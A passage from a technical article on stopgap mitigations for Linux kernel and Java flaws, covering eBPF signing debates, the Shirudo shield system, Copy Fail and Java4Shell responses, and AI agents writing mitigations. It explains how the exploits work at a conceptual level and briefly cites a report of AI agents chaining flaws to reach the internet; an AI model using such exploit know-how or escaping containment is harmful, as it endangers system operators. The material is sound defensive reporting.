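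Singh replied that checking a trusted loader, which then checks the data, is equivalent to checking everything. Starovoitov compared the loader to a self-extracting archive, whose signature covers the archive but not the files it later unpacks. He added that the kernel also calls security modules before it has finished loading a kernel module. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, rejected the comparison with kernel modules because the code that loads them is part of the kernel, whereas a library generates the eBPF loaders. Starovoitov refused Boscaccy's patches.

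The design now in the Linux kernel documentation nevertheless resolves most of the objection. The kernel checks the loader and its data together, and the result is final before the LSM hook runs. Singh was right that a correct loader gives the same protection against altered data, but the newer design is easier to audit because it doesn't rely on each loader to make the check. The verifier may still reject the program after the hook runs, so a security module that needs to record completed loads has to use a later hook.

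Singh warns that a simple rule against unsigned programs breaks tools that generate eBPF programs as they run, such as bpftrace, which administrators use to diagnose problems, and Cilium, Isovalent's networking software. One alternative is to let selected tools load unsigned programs if the tools come from a disk partition that the kernel protects against changes. But an intruder could use an exempted general-purpose tool to load almost anything.

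### What else changed from Tetragon

Besides replacing the policy language with code, the developers removed the process that Tetragon keeps running in user space, so they call Shirudo "agentless". The LSM program and the shields stay in the kernel, so an intruder can't disable them by killing a process. A recent addition lets eBPF programs send status messages and alerts over the network from inside the kernel. This removes another reason for a permanent process, but it also puts more code where a flaw can affect the whole machine.

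Tetragon has monitoring and enforcement built in, whereas Shirudo's core only protects itself and handles upatches. Everything else, including ordinary monitoring, comes as an upatch, so an operator can add a function without upgrading Shirudo. But the operator has to manage signing keys, a build system and a registry, which a small company may find harder than writing a Tetragon policy.

### Preparing a machine in advance

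For production use, Shirudo needs a TPM 2.0 chip and a Linux kernel with Shirudo's patches, according to Zorz. The kernel must also boot with BPF LSM enabled and the operator's key in the keyring. Shirudo supports x86-64, ARM64 and RISC-V processors.

An ordinary server therefore can't start using Shirudo on the day a flaw becomes public without first rebooting into a kernel that supports it. If the corrected kernel is already available, the operator might as well boot into that instead. But a company that regularly restarts its servers, as Cloudflare does every four weeks, could install the Shirudo-capable kernel during a scheduled restart and load shields without rebooting from then on. Many small embedded devices, which are often the hardest to update, have no TPM, and this limits Shirudo's use on them.

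The special kernel may also conflict with live patching, because a distributor's live patches won't work on a kernel that the operator has modified. Unless the distributor includes Shirudo's changes in its own kernel, the operator has to choose between Shirudo and the distributor's live patches, or build live patches in-house. Fastabend and colleagues criticise distributors for departing from upstream's stable kernels, but Shirudo's users currently have to do the same. The need for a special kernel may shrink as the changes reach the mainline kernel and then the distributors.

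## Copy Fail: stopgaps for a flaw in the kernel

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) lets any user of an unprotected Linux machine gain root access within seconds. Researchers at Xint Code, part of the security company Theori, disclosed it on 29 April 2026 and published a working exploit. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes the exploit as a 732-byte Python script that works on essentially all Linux distributions. Xint Code reports that its AI scanner found the flaw in the kernel's cryptography code after about an hour.

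### How a user reaches the faulty code

The kernel has its own encryption code, which it uses for tasks such as encrypting network connections. Ordinary programs can also use this code, through a type of socket called AF_ALG. A program needs no special rights to create the socket, *bind* it to an algorithm and send it data. A kernel module called `algif_aead` handles requests for one family of algorithms.

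In 2017, developers made this module faster by letting it use the same memory for input and output. That memory can include parts of the *page cache*, the copy of recently used files that the kernel keeps in memory for all programs. One algorithm, `authencesn`, writes four bytes of temporary data past the end of its output. Since the 2017 change, those bytes can end up in the cached copy of a file that the user may read but not modify.

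An attacker can use this flaw to alter the cached copy of `su`, a program that always runs with root rights, and then start it. Hendricks (2026) points out in *CopyFail (CVE-2026-31431)* that the file on disk doesn't change, so tools that check it find nothing wrong. Containers on the same machine share the page cache, so an attacker in one container can threaten the whole machine.

An operator can interrupt this sequence by stopping a program from creating or binding the socket, or by disabling the module or the algorithm. The official fix leaves the socket, module and algorithm available and undoes the 2017 change, so that the module writes its output to separate memory again.

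### Four weeks between the fix and the disclosure

The dates up to 29 April come mainly from Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The researchers report the flaw privately to the kernel's developers |
| 1 April | The fix enters the mainline kernel |
| 11 April | Versions 6.18.22 and 6.19.12 include the fix |
| 22 April | The kernel team publishes the CVE; Red Hat rates it moderate |
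| 29 April | Xint Code publishes the flaw and the exploit; Ubuntu starts blocking the module |
| 30 April | Upstream prepares fixed versions of its older long-term kernels; Cloudflare blocks the exploit on its servers |
| 1 May | AlmaLinux releases corrected kernels; the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| 2 May | SUSE releases a corrected kernel; KernelCare offers live patches for several distributions |
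| 4 May | Red Hat releases its first corrected kernel; Cloudflare resumes its reboots |
| 5 to 11 May | SUSE live patches appear for three of its kernels |
| 11 May | Rocky Linux announces corrected kernels |
| 12 May | Red Hat releases a live patch for two kernel builds |

The fix had been public for four weeks when the exploit appeared, but only the newest kernel versions included it. On the evening of the disclosure, Eddie Chapman wrote to the oss-security mailing list that the long-term versions 6.12, 6.6, 6.1, 5.15 and 5.10 still lacked it. Installing every update to these versions on the day of its release therefore gave no protection against the flaw.

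The fix did not apply cleanly to the older code. Sam James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, tried to adapt it but ran into changes in the surrounding code and wasn't confident enough in the result to release it immediately. He decided to disable `authencesn` instead, although IPsec, a protocol for encrypted network connections, can depend on it.

At about 07:16 UTC on 30 April, 15 hours after the disclosure, Kroah-Hartman announced that he would release fixed versions of the older kernels in about an hour. The backports had been missing for four weeks, but they were ready in less than a day once people knew they were urgent.

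Before then, there had been little sign that the flaw was urgent. According to a message on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026), 168 kernel CVEs received severity scores on 25 April, ranging from 7.1 to 9.8. Copy Fail scored 7.8. The distributors had received no private warning either. James explained that they get one only if the person who reports a kernel flaw contacts their mailing list, which had not happened here.

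AlmaLinux (2026) and Hendricks both thanked the researchers for disclosing the flaw responsibly. The researchers gave the kernel developers five weeks, but the kernel's guidelines would also have allowed them to alert the distributors after 1 April. With that warning, the distributors could probably have had corrected kernels ready on 29 April. A module for the attack toolkit Metasploit was available that day, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited two days later. According to GCVE (2026), CISA's deadline for action was 15 May.

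### Disabling the module

The researchers recommended preventing the kernel from loading `algif_aead`. This takes one line in a configuration file and a command to unload the module if it is already loaded. Canonical sent the configuration line to Ubuntu users on the day of the disclosure, in an update to the package that manages kernel modules. No other stopgap for Copy Fail reached so many machines so quickly. Stanescu (2026) notes in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* that most Ubuntu machines install security updates automatically within 24 hours.

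Once the module is blocked, programs that use it should fall back on their own encryption code, but Stanescu warned that some might not be able to. Unloading the module may fail if a program is using it, and the operator then has to reboot. Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) describes the block as harmless on typical systems, because disk encryption, SSH, IPsec and the standard builds of OpenSSL don't use AF_ALG sockets.

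The block does nothing on Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and its relatives, including AlmaLinux, Rocky Linux and Oracle Linux, because `algif_aead` is built into their kernels rather than loaded as a module. Red Hat instead offered its customers three versions of a boot option that stops the kernel from starting the faulty code. One disables the entire AF_ALG interface, another only the part that `algif_aead` provides, and the third only the `authencesn` algorithm. All three require a reboot to take effect, and from 4 May a customer with RHEL 9 could usually reboot into the corrected kernel instead.

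Xint Code also advised operators to use *seccomp*, which filters the system calls of selected processes, to stop untrusted containers from creating AF_ALG sockets. Linuxfabrik objects that a rule for containers alone is not enough. The two recommendations are compatible, because a seccomp filter protects against the containers it applies to but not against a user who logs in to the machine directly.

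### Cloudflare's response

Cloudflare updates its kernels more regularly than most companies, but Copy Fail still became public before most of its servers had the fix. Arges, Zaman and Islam, in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, explain that the company builds its own kernel about once a week from upstream's long-term versions, tests each build, and installs it during the four-week reboot cycle. These kernels have usually included a fix for weeks by the time the CVE becomes public. But on 29 April most of the servers ran version 6.12, which had not received the fix, and only some had moved to 6.18.

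That evening, engineers tried to remove the module in a Cloudflare test data centre. Other software depended on it, so they reversed the change before it reached any server in normal use. They needed a way to let only legitimate programs use the interface.

Cloudflare already had a tool for loading BPF LSM programs. Overnight, engineers drafted one for the security check that runs whenever a process binds a socket:

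```
if    the socket is not an AF_ALG socket
then  allow
if    the calling program's path is on the list
then  allow
else  refuse
```

A process must bind the socket before it can request encryption, so a process that the rule blocks never reaches the faulty code.

By the next morning the program was ready for use, but the engineers still had to check that the list was complete. They used another eBPF tool to record which programs created AF_ALG sockets, and within hours they had data from hundreds of thousands of servers. The only legitimate user was an internal service they already knew about. A few hours of data could have missed a program that uses the interface once a month, but the risk was much smaller than with no data. They switched on the rule that evening and confirmed on a test machine that the exploit no longer worked.

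Cloudflare's post gives no total time, but its timeline is consistent with the 26 to 30 hours that Fastabend and colleagues give. The flaw was disclosed at 16:00 UTC on 29 April, and the rule went out on the evening of 30 April, which their range places between 18:00 and 22:00. Engineers began assessing the flaw at about 21:00 on 29 April, so their own work took 21 to 25 hours.

Replacing the kernels took much longer. After upstream released the fix for 6.12, Cloudflare's automation built a corrected kernel, and the company chose to install that instead of hurrying the move to 6.18. Reboots resumed on 4 May at the normal pace. Engineers manually rebooted the servers that had gone through the reboot cycle earlier in the week without the fix.

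Cloudflare (2026) published its account on 7 May, before the cycle ended, and gave no end date. A four-week cycle that began on 4 May would end around 1 June, so some servers probably relied on the BPF LSM rule for about a month. During that time, an attacker who took over the one permitted service could still have used the flaw.

Cloudflare also searched its kernel logs from the 48 hours before the disclosure for the trace that the exploit leaves, and found none. But anyone could have worked out the flaw from the fix after 1 April, and this search would have missed an attack in the middle of the month. The company's general monitoring, which looks for unusual behaviour, might have detected one. It flagged the exploit within minutes when engineers tested it, although by then an attacker would already have had root access.

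### Red Hat's rule for OpenShift

Red Hat also used BPF LSM to protect customers of OpenShift, its platform for running containers on a group of machines. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431 Mitigation for Managed OpenShift (Zero-Reboot BPF LSM DaemonSet)* applies to versions of OpenShift that run as a managed service on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, among others. A *DaemonSet* is an instruction to run one copy of a program on every machine in the group. An administrator can therefore protect all the machines with a single command, and machines that join later receive the rule automatically. Red Hat's *Mitigating 'Copy Fail' Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431) using Advanced Cluster Management Governance Policy* gives customers who manage many groups a choice between the DaemonSet and the boot option.

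The boot option requires every machine to restart, normally one at a time so that containers can move to other machines. *Solution* (wangzheng422, 2026) compares the measures available on OpenShift and lists the eBPF DaemonSet as the only one that Red Hat supported and that needed no reboot. Red Hat doesn't support loading live patches by hand on OpenShift's version of Linux.

Cozystack's *copy-fail-blocker* is an open-source program of the same type. It has no list of exceptions like Cloudflare's, and refuses every attempt by an ordinary program to create an AF_ALG socket. An operator could use the blocker without first finding out which programs need the interface, but any that did would stop working or have to fall back on other encryption code.

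A blocker deployed as a DaemonSet leaves the node unprotected after each reboot until the blocker starts. Miggo warns that it has to start before any other container, since a malicious container that starts first can run the exploit.

### Live patches and corrected kernels

KernelCare, a service that covers many distributions, released the earliest live patches. According to Yourwebhoster.eu's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), KernelCare had released patches for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, AlmaLinux 9, Rocky Linux 9, Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04, and several other systems by 2 May. Red Hat's first corrected kernel came two days later. KernelCare had to wait for the upstream fix but not for each distributor to package it.

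The distributors' own live patches came after their first corrected kernels:

- SUSE's *Security update for the Linux Kernel* (2026) delivered a corrected kernel for one of its products on 2 May. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050597* (2026) records a SUSE live patch for a real-time kernel on 5 May, and two later bulletins record live patches for standard kernels on 9 and 11 May.
- Red Hat released its first corrected kernel on 4 May, and Red Hat (2026) published a live patch for two builds of the RHEL 9 kernel on 12 May. Other builds may have received theirs earlier.
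- Canonical's live patch, version 120.2, covers kernels for Ubuntu 18.04 to 24.04, as a security notice from Ubuntu shows.

A Red Hat customer running one of those two builds who waited for the live patch avoided a reboot but stayed exposed for eight more days, unless they had another stopgap in place.

A live patch has fewer side effects than the other stopgaps, because it corrects the module and lets every program keep using it. It also changes more of the kernel. The Red Hat live patch that wangzheng422 examined replaces 15 functions. Some of them handle IPsec traffic and probably belong to other fixes, since Red Hat's live patches are cumulative.

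Distributors released corrected kernels at very different times. AlmaLinux normally follows Red Hat, but this time it decided not to wait. It built kernels from the upstream fix on the day of the disclosure, asked its users to test them, and released them on 1 May, 53 hours after the exploit. Rocky Linux, also based on Red Hat's system, announced its corrected kernels ten days later. One of Canonical's notices for corrected Ubuntu kernels, *USN-8277-1* (2026), is dated 19 May. Users of the kernels it covers may have relied on blocking the module for almost three weeks.

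### The options compared

| Measure | Available from | Side effects | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the module | 29 April (Ubuntu) | Programs lose access to `algif_aead` | The module must be loadable |
| Boot option | 30 April (Red Hat) | Programs lose access to the disabled part | Reboot |
| BPF LSM with a list | Evening of 30 April (Cloudflare) | Programs missing from the list lose access | BPF LSM already active; a survey of which programs use AF_ALG |
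| Live patch | 2 May (KernelCare), 5 to 12 May (SUSE, Red Hat) | None intended | A kernel that the service supports |
| Corrected kernel | 1 May (AlmaLinux) to 11 May (Rocky Linux) or later | Interruption during the reboot | None |

Canonical's block came at least a day before Cloudflare's rule because Canonical accepted the risk that some programs would stop working. Cloudflare had already found a service that would have broken, so it spent most of a day looking for others. A small company with a few Ubuntu servers could reasonably have blocked the module at once and dealt with any complaints afterwards.

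Cloudflare builds its own kernel, so it couldn't have used a distributor's live patch. It could have made one from the upstream fix, but only after somebody had backported the fix to version 6.12. The BPF LSM rule didn't depend on that work, and engineers had drafted it by the morning the backport appeared.

### Why a web application firewall was no substitute

Red Hat's bulletin describes the attacker as a user with a local account. Like most attacks on the kernel, Copy Fail consists of system calls, which a web application firewall does not inspect.

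Keeping intruders out of the web applications would not have been enough either. Hendricks names three types of machine that were in particular danger: servers shared by several customers, machines that run containers, and machines that automatically build and test software. People routinely run their own programs on all three. If a stranger proposes a change to an open-source project, a test machine may run the stranger's code within minutes. The request that delivers the code is legitimate, and a firewall that blocked it would block the project's normal work. Cloudflare, which sells a web application firewall, still had to protect its own servers inside the kernel.

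### Blocking early or blocking precisely

Fastabend and colleagues, the developers of Shirudo, use Copy Fail as an example of a flaw that is easy to block far from the fault. Refusing to create the socket stops the attack, but the faulty write happens much deeper in the kernel. They note that such measures often have to cover more than the flaw itself and have more severe side effects, so a person has to judge whether they are worth using.

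Whoever writes the socket rule needs to know only that the exploit uses the AF_ALG interface. The kernel already has a security check at that point, and the rule is a few lines long. But it blocks every use of the interface, and almost all of those uses have nothing to do with the flaw. Cloudflare's list of exceptions reduces the side effects, but the rule's writer must find out which programs to put on it.

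A more precise rule could check the algorithm name that a process must give when it binds the socket and refuse only `authencesn`, leaving other algorithms available to all programs. But the rule's author must be sure that no other algorithm has the same flaw and that the rule recognises every way of requesting `authencesn`.

A guard at the faulty write would have to determine whether the four bytes are about to go into the cached copy of a file. The kernel has no security check there, so an eBPF program would need a probe at the right instruction and a safe way to abandon the operation. Someone who understands the code well enough to write that guard is nearly able to write the fix.

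A broad block can be more useful than a precise fix. Cozystack's program can also block the sockets that one variant of Dirty Frag, a related kernel flaw, depends on. Xint Code recommended keeping AF_ALG closed to untrusted programs even on machines with the corrected kernel. Few programs need the interface, and closing it also protects against undiscovered flaws in it.

OpenAI and Cisco did not release Shirudo until November, so we can only infer how it would have changed the response to Copy Fail. A Shirudo shield would probably have resembled Cozystack's rule or Cloudflare's, since both use hooks that Shirudo supports. It would have loaded early in the boot process, avoiding the gap that a DaemonSet leaves after a reboot. It would probably not have saved Cloudflare much time, because the company already had a tool for distributing BPF LSM programs and spent its time drafting and testing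 the rule and finding out which programs used the interface. A company without such a tool could have gained more, but only if its servers had already been running a kernel with Shirudo's patches on 29 April.

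## Java4Shell: stopgaps for a flaw in an application runtime

Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) is a flaw in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java on which most suppliers base their own. An attacker can send a Java program malformed text that overwrites part of the program's memory. In some products, this lets the attacker run code without logging in. The flaw and its fix were published together on 17 November 2026. Kernel live patching can't help, because Java runs in user space. Operators who could not update at once could use web application firewall rules or a setting that turns off the faulty code. On 23 November OpenAI and Cisco reported a test in which a Shirudo shield also blocked an attack.

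### A length below zero

Programs use Base64 to write binary data, such as a login token or an uploaded file, as text. Every three bytes become four characters. If the last group is incomplete, one or two equals signs pad it out, so padded Base64 always has a length divisible by four.

Java's Base64 decoder is ordinary Java code, which the Java virtual machine (JVM) normally stops from writing outside its own memory. But because decoding is so common, OpenJDK also includes a faster version in hand-written machine code, called an *intrinsic*. Foojay's *Java4Shell From the JVM Side* (2026) explains that the JVM switches to the intrinsic once a program uses the decoder heavily, which happens within moments of startup on a busy server. The intrinsic processes 64 characters at a time, without Java's usual memory checks.

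The intrinsic mishandles the characters left over after the last full block. If their padding is wrong in a certain way, it calculates a negative number of bytes to write, then writes a full 64 bytes. *Java4Shell* (2026), by Calif, the security company that found the flaw, gives an example with a 50-byte buffer. The first block has already filled 48 bytes, so two of the 64 new bytes fit and the other 62 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Java detects the invalid text and reports an error only after the memory is damaged.

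The intrinsic only runs on processors with the AVX-512 VBMI instructions, which Intel processors have from the Ice Lake generation on and AMD processors from Zen 4 on. ARM processors use a separate version without the flaw. The same container can therefore be safe on one server and exploitable on another, and an operator can't tell which is which from a list of installed software. In a cluster that moves containers between different kinds of machine, a service could become exploitable without anyone changing it.

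### Affected products

The flaw affects OpenJDK 17.0.6 and later, including the current versions 21, 25 and 27, and the builds that Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat and others derive from them. Standard Java 8 and 11 don't have it. According to GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026), version 17.0.6 came out on 17 January 2023, so the flaw went unreported for almost four years.

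Calif took over eleven products in their default settings:

- **Without logging in:** the login server Keycloak, Atlassian's Jira and Confluence, JFrog Artifactory, the build server Jenkins, and PingFederate.
- **After logging in:** the Apache Kafka message broker, Apache Solr, Elasticsearch, Gerrit and Spinnaker.

Keycloak is in the first group because it must decode tokens and cookies to identify a user. Calif also attacked sample applications built with the Spring Boot and Struts frameworks, and another researcher found a way to attack Java programs that merely connect to a malicious server. Schwartz and Bar (2026), in *CVE-2026-114938 OpenJDK RCE (Java4Shell)*, list Elasticsearch among the products an attacker can take over without logging in. Calif's separate lists are probably more accurate, since Calif carried out the attacks.

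Calif rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, while OpenJDK and Oracle rate it 8.1 on CVSS 3.1. Researchers disagree more about how easily attackers can exploit it. Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, considers the flaw real but comparatively hard to exploit, and compares the publicity around it to marketing. An attacker has to get around memory address randomisation, no exploit works on every application, and a single malicious request usually just crashes the JVM.

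But tailoring an attack to one application has become cheap. Using AI tools, a Calif researcher found the flaw in an hour and built a first working exploit two hours later, for less than $200 in model costs. Schwartz and Bar report that the AI system at their company, Wiz, independently built a demonstration exploit within two hours, before the full details were public. They still expect attackers to concentrate on common packaged products, where the same memory layout occurs on many machines. Condon's assessment is therefore more reassuring for an operator worried about indiscriminate mass attacks than for a bank that an attacker has singled out.

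### Two measures that need a restart

The fixed builds came out at 21:00 UTC on 17 November, and Calif published its account 13 minutes later. Java users whose supplier had a fix ready could install it almost immediately, but they then had to restart every Java process. The exploit for Copy Fail, by contrast, appeared before most distributions had a corrected kernel.

Finding every copy of Java takes longer than installing the fix on one. Many products, including Elasticsearch, come with their own copy, which isn't updated with the server's main Java installation. Companies that supply Java to others also needed time to provide fixes. According to Upsun's *Java security patches*, the hosting company's images for Java 21 and two versions of Kafka had fixed builds on 19 November, but its Java 25 image had only a mitigation.

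Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026), an article from the Java supplier Azul, counts four Java runtime updates in 29 days. An operator who installed each one promptly would have restarted every Java service about once a week.

The simplest stopgap is an option that the operator adds to the command that starts Java:

```
-XX:-UseBASE64Intrinsics
```

Schwartz and Bar recommend the option that makes the JVM use the ordinary Java decoder, which doesn't have the flaw. They also list a second option, which keeps the JVM from using any AVX-512 instructions. Both can make an application slower, but the first should matter little to a service that only decodes short login tokens. Calif doubts that a program handling a few hundred bytes needs the fast decoder at all.

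The option also requires a restart, and CrowdSec's *Java4Shell virtual patch* (2026) notes that operators must recreate containers with the new setting, not just restart the old ones. Since a restart is necessary either way, an operator who already has a tested, fixed build should install that. The option is useful when the fixed build doesn't exist yet, for instance because a supplier has to update the Java inside its product, or when the operator needs time to test the build. Less can go wrong with the option than with a new build, because it leaves the Java version unchanged.

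### Rules for web application firewalls

CrowdSec, which makes an open-source firewall, released a rule that doesn't require restarting the Java service. According to its 30 November report, *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), it did so 14 hours after the disclosure, at about 11:00 UTC on 18 November. Fastly's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* announces a similar virtual patch for customers of its content delivery network.

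The first rules for Log4Shell looked for telltale words, which attackers soon learned to disguise. CrowdSec avoided this mistake. The public demonstrations of Java4Shell repeat a single letter, but the flaw doesn't depend on which letters the text contains, so an attacker could get past a rule for that letter by changing one character. CrowdSec's rule checks the form of the text instead:

```
if    a value looks like Base64 and has at least 32 characters
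and   it ends in "="
and   its length is not a multiple of 4
then  block the request
```

Correctly padded Base64 can't match, so the rule should cause few false positives. CrowdSec says legitimate tokens can't match at all. It tested the rule on a large collection of valid tokens and cookies, as well as on the public demonstrations and variants of them. But a false positive still seems possible if an application uses a long non-Base64 cookie that ends in an equals sign.

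False negatives are a bigger problem. The rule inspects only the two headers that carry login credentials, all cookies, and the parameters that public exploits use against Keycloak, Jira and other products. If a company's own application decodes a field called `attachment`, an attacker can send malformed Base64 there, and the rule won't inspect it. The company could add the field to the rule if it knew that the application decodes it, but that may be hard to establish because the decoding often happens in a library that the company's developers didn't write. Schwartz and Bar conclude that such rules will never completely cover applications that companies write for themselves.

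The rule also takes time to reach some firewalls. CrowdSec's Linux packages fetch new rules once a day, so without a manual update a server could have received this one up to 38 hours after disclosure. Installations on Docker, Kubernetes and Windows have no scheduled update, so their operators have to fetch new rules themselves.

### The Elasticsearch test

OpenAI and Cisco used Java4Shell to demonstrate Shirudo at its release on 23 November. Zorz reports that the team had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write a shield that adds an input check to Java's Base64 decoder. The team attached the shield to a running Elasticsearch process and tried an exploit. The shield rejected the malicious input, and Elasticsearch kept running. OpenAI says the process did not need a restart.

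Zorz notes that Shirudo's developers also ran the test and set its conditions. The team attached the shield before attempting the exploit, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026), and this condition made the task easier. In a real emergency, attackers may start while the shield is still being prepared, and neither a shield nor a live patch can undo earlier damage.

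The error message also doesn't prove that the shield stopped the overwrite, because Java reports an error for this kind of malformed text even without a shield, only too late. Elasticsearch staying up is better evidence, since one malicious request usually crashes an unprotected JVM, but it isn't conclusive. Running the same exploit against an unprotected copy of the service would settle the matter, but Zorz doesn't mention such a comparison.

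MoveTheNeedle.news points out that the published account doesn't give the total time between Codex receiving information about the flaw and a shield being ready for review. This is the most important missing figure, because the tool is meant to shorten the wait for a fix. Neither Zorz nor MoveTheNeedle.news reports how much the check slowed Elasticsearch, how many legitimate requests the team ran through it, or whether the team tried other forms of the malicious input. A busy search service may decode Base64 thousands of times a second, so the slowdown from even a short check should be measured. The test shows that a shield of this type can work, but an operator would need these figures before putting one on a production server.

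The fix and Calif's description of the cause had both been available for six days when OpenAI and Cisco published the result, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could have written the shield without them. Operators with ordinary servers would have had to reboot into Shirudo's modified kernel before they could use the shield. Restarting only Elasticsearch, with a fixed Java or the option that turns off the intrinsic, would have been quicker and less disruptive. The shield would have saved a restart only for operators already running Shirudo, and hardly anyone outside the two companies can have been running it by then.

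### A shield written in Java

The Elasticsearch shield falls outside Fastabend and colleagues' definition of an upatch because the part that blocks the attack is Java code, not an eBPF program.

An eBPF program at an LSM hook could not have done the same job, because decoding Base64 is a calculation inside the Java process and triggers no LSM hook. It could block a later step, such as Elasticsearch starting a command shell, but by then the attacker would already have overwritten memory and might have read secrets from it. Calif compares the possible leak to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers.

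The shield instead changes the decoder's bytecode. The check has to come before the call to the intrinsic. If the shield's author put it in the method that the intrinsic replaces, the JVM would skip the check as soon as it switched to the fast version. A simple check might look like this:

```
before the fast decoder starts:
if    the text ends in "=" and its length is not a multiple of 4
then  report invalid Base64
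else  decode the text as usual
```

This is almost the same condition as in CrowdSec's rule. But Java's decoding mode for email attachments ignores line breaks, so a valid attachment can have a total length that isn't a multiple of four, and this check would reject it. A real shield would have to exclude line breaks from the count, and its author would have to test it with such attachments.

Another disadvantage of a Java shield, besides the weaker signature check, is that the kernel's verifier never examines it, so the added code might never finish or might interfere with the rest of the decoder. An error in the shield could make Elasticsearch reject valid logins or stop working. However, the JVM's memory checks still apply to the added code, and a mistake would normally affect one service rather than the whole machine.

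### Loading at startup or into a running process

In the Elasticsearch test, the Java shield took effect in a running process, as Zorz describes, rather than at startup, as Bisi describes. OpenAI says the service was running and needed no restart, and Isovalent, whose engineers helped build Shirudo, also describes protecting a running instance.

Bisi was probably describing the usual setup. A Java agent loaded at startup can also change the decoder's bytecode when a new shield arrives. If Shirudo works this way, both accounts are correct, because the JVM must start with the right configuration but each new shield can take effect without another restart.

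Zorz doesn't say whether the team started Elasticsearch with any special settings. An operator should find this out before relying on Shirudo, because Java 21 began to warn about agents that attach to a running process, in preparation for blocking them by default. Once Java blocks them, a service started without permission for such agents might need a restart before it can receive its first shield.

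If a call to the decoder is in progress when the code changes, it finishes with the old version. This matters little here, as it does for a live patch that adds a bounds check.

### The same condition in two places

A firewall and a check inside the decoder can test nearly the same condition on very different data. The firewall's rules can only approximate which parts of a request the application will decode. The check inside the decoder runs on the exact text to be decoded, after the application has decompressed the request, unpacked its fields and split any tokens into parts. Tricks that make a firewall parse a request incorrectly therefore don't affect this check.

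The decoder receives the text however it arrives. In the attack on Java programs that connect to a malicious server, for example, the dangerous data arrives in the server's reply, which a firewall that inspects incoming web requests does not check.

However, the decoder check has to be in every Java process, and the operator must be able to change how those processes run. One firewall can protect a hundred applications. It also has access to the sender's address, so it can block further requests from there. An operator using Shirudo would therefore still have reason to turn on the firewall rule, particularly for the hours before a shield was ready.

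| Measure | Available from | Restart of the Java service | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Java release | 17 November | Yes | Copies of Java inside other products need their own update |
| Option to turn off the intrinsic | 17 November | Yes | Decoding may be slower |
| CrowdSec's firewall rule | 18 November | No | Covers only certain headers, cookies and parameters |
| Shirudo shield | 23 November, as a test | No, in the test | Needs a prepared machine; no published figures on side effects |

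### Attacks up to the end of November

Attackers were slower to try Java4Shell than Log4Shell, which they tried within minutes of its disclosure. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, had seen no attempts three and a half hours after the Java4Shell fix came out. By 19 November, GreyNoise, Cloudflare and the security company watchTowr were reporting probes and attempted exploits, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack (Kovacs, 2026, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*). On 30 November, CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation.

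The difference makes sense, since a single line of text could work against almost any program that used Log4j, while a Java4Shell attack has to fit its target. Calif has also withheld its exploits for particular products. If someone publishes one for Jira or Jenkins, attacks could rise quickly.

These reports are better at revealing widespread attacks than targeted ones, because an attacker who prepared an exploit for one company might send it only there, where no monitoring service would see it. *Analytics Story* (Bencherchali and Erdogan, 2026) describes how operators can search their logs for malformed Base64 and unusual Java errors, but warns that these signs don't prove an overwrite took place.

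## What changes when an AI agent writes the mitigation

Codex wrote the shield in the Elasticsearch test, and Shirudo's developers expect AI agents to write many others. An *agent* here is a language model that can run programs, read the results and try again. Fastabend and colleagues gave Shirudo no policy language because they believe agents work far better with code.

### The argument for code

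Isovalent argues in three steps:

1. AI agents write code well and can quickly take in large amounts of technical detail.
2. Policy languages, consoles and configuration files hide this detail to help people, so they limit what an agent can do.
3. An agent should therefore write mitigations as code.

Agents seem able to write eBPF programs. In an experiment the developers presented in October 2026, a language model wrote programs to detect 489 flaws, and verifier errors remained unresolved for only 34. But Isovalent may exaggerate how much detail an agent can handle. It writes that an agent doesn't mind reverse engineering several million lines of assembly code, yet Fastabend and colleagues keep Shirudo's source code in small pieces so that agents don't lose track of the context.

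A policy language can also be too limited to express a mitigation. The Tetragon policy shown earlier compares a file's path with a fixed string. The guard against Towelroot has to compare two addresses, and the guard for the radio driver has to add 2 to a number before comparing it with the buffer's size. A policy language can express these conditions only if its developers provided for them. An agent that writes eBPF code doesn't have to wait for the developers to add support.

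A restricted language can still cover many flaws. VulShield's rules can't write to memory or add code, yet they fully covered 31 of the 32 flaws in its test and partly covered the other. The October experiment measured only code, so it doesn't show how much a policy language limits an agent. A fair comparison would have the same agent write Tetragon policies for the same flaws.

Even if agents are better at writing code than policies, mitigations may still be better written as policies, because a person has to approve each shield. Isovalent itself says that people benefit from abstractions that hide machine-level details. An administrator can read the Tetragon policy and see which file it protects and what happens to a process that opens it. To review an equivalent eBPF program, the administrator has to know how the kernel stores paths and check that the program reads them correctly. Each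 new program also needs its own tests, whereas Tetragon's developers test the code behind their policies once for all users.

Writing shields as code therefore makes the author's work easier but the reviewer's harder. That is worthwhile if no policy could express the mitigation. Otherwise, the agent could write a policy, and the reviewer would have less to check.

The developers' other reason for using agents is speed. Their slides describe the usual deployment cycle as built for slow human adversaries, and quote a technical report about AI agents that chained together several new flaws to reach the internet. Thomas Graf, Cisco's chief technology officer for security, calls update cycles of several months unacceptable when attackers exploit flaws before they are disclosed (Goodtech, *OpenAI et Cisco lancent Shirudo*, 2026). However, faster writing doesn't help against flaws that only attackers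 have found, because defenders must know of a flaw before anyone can write a shield for it.

### From a report to a signed shield

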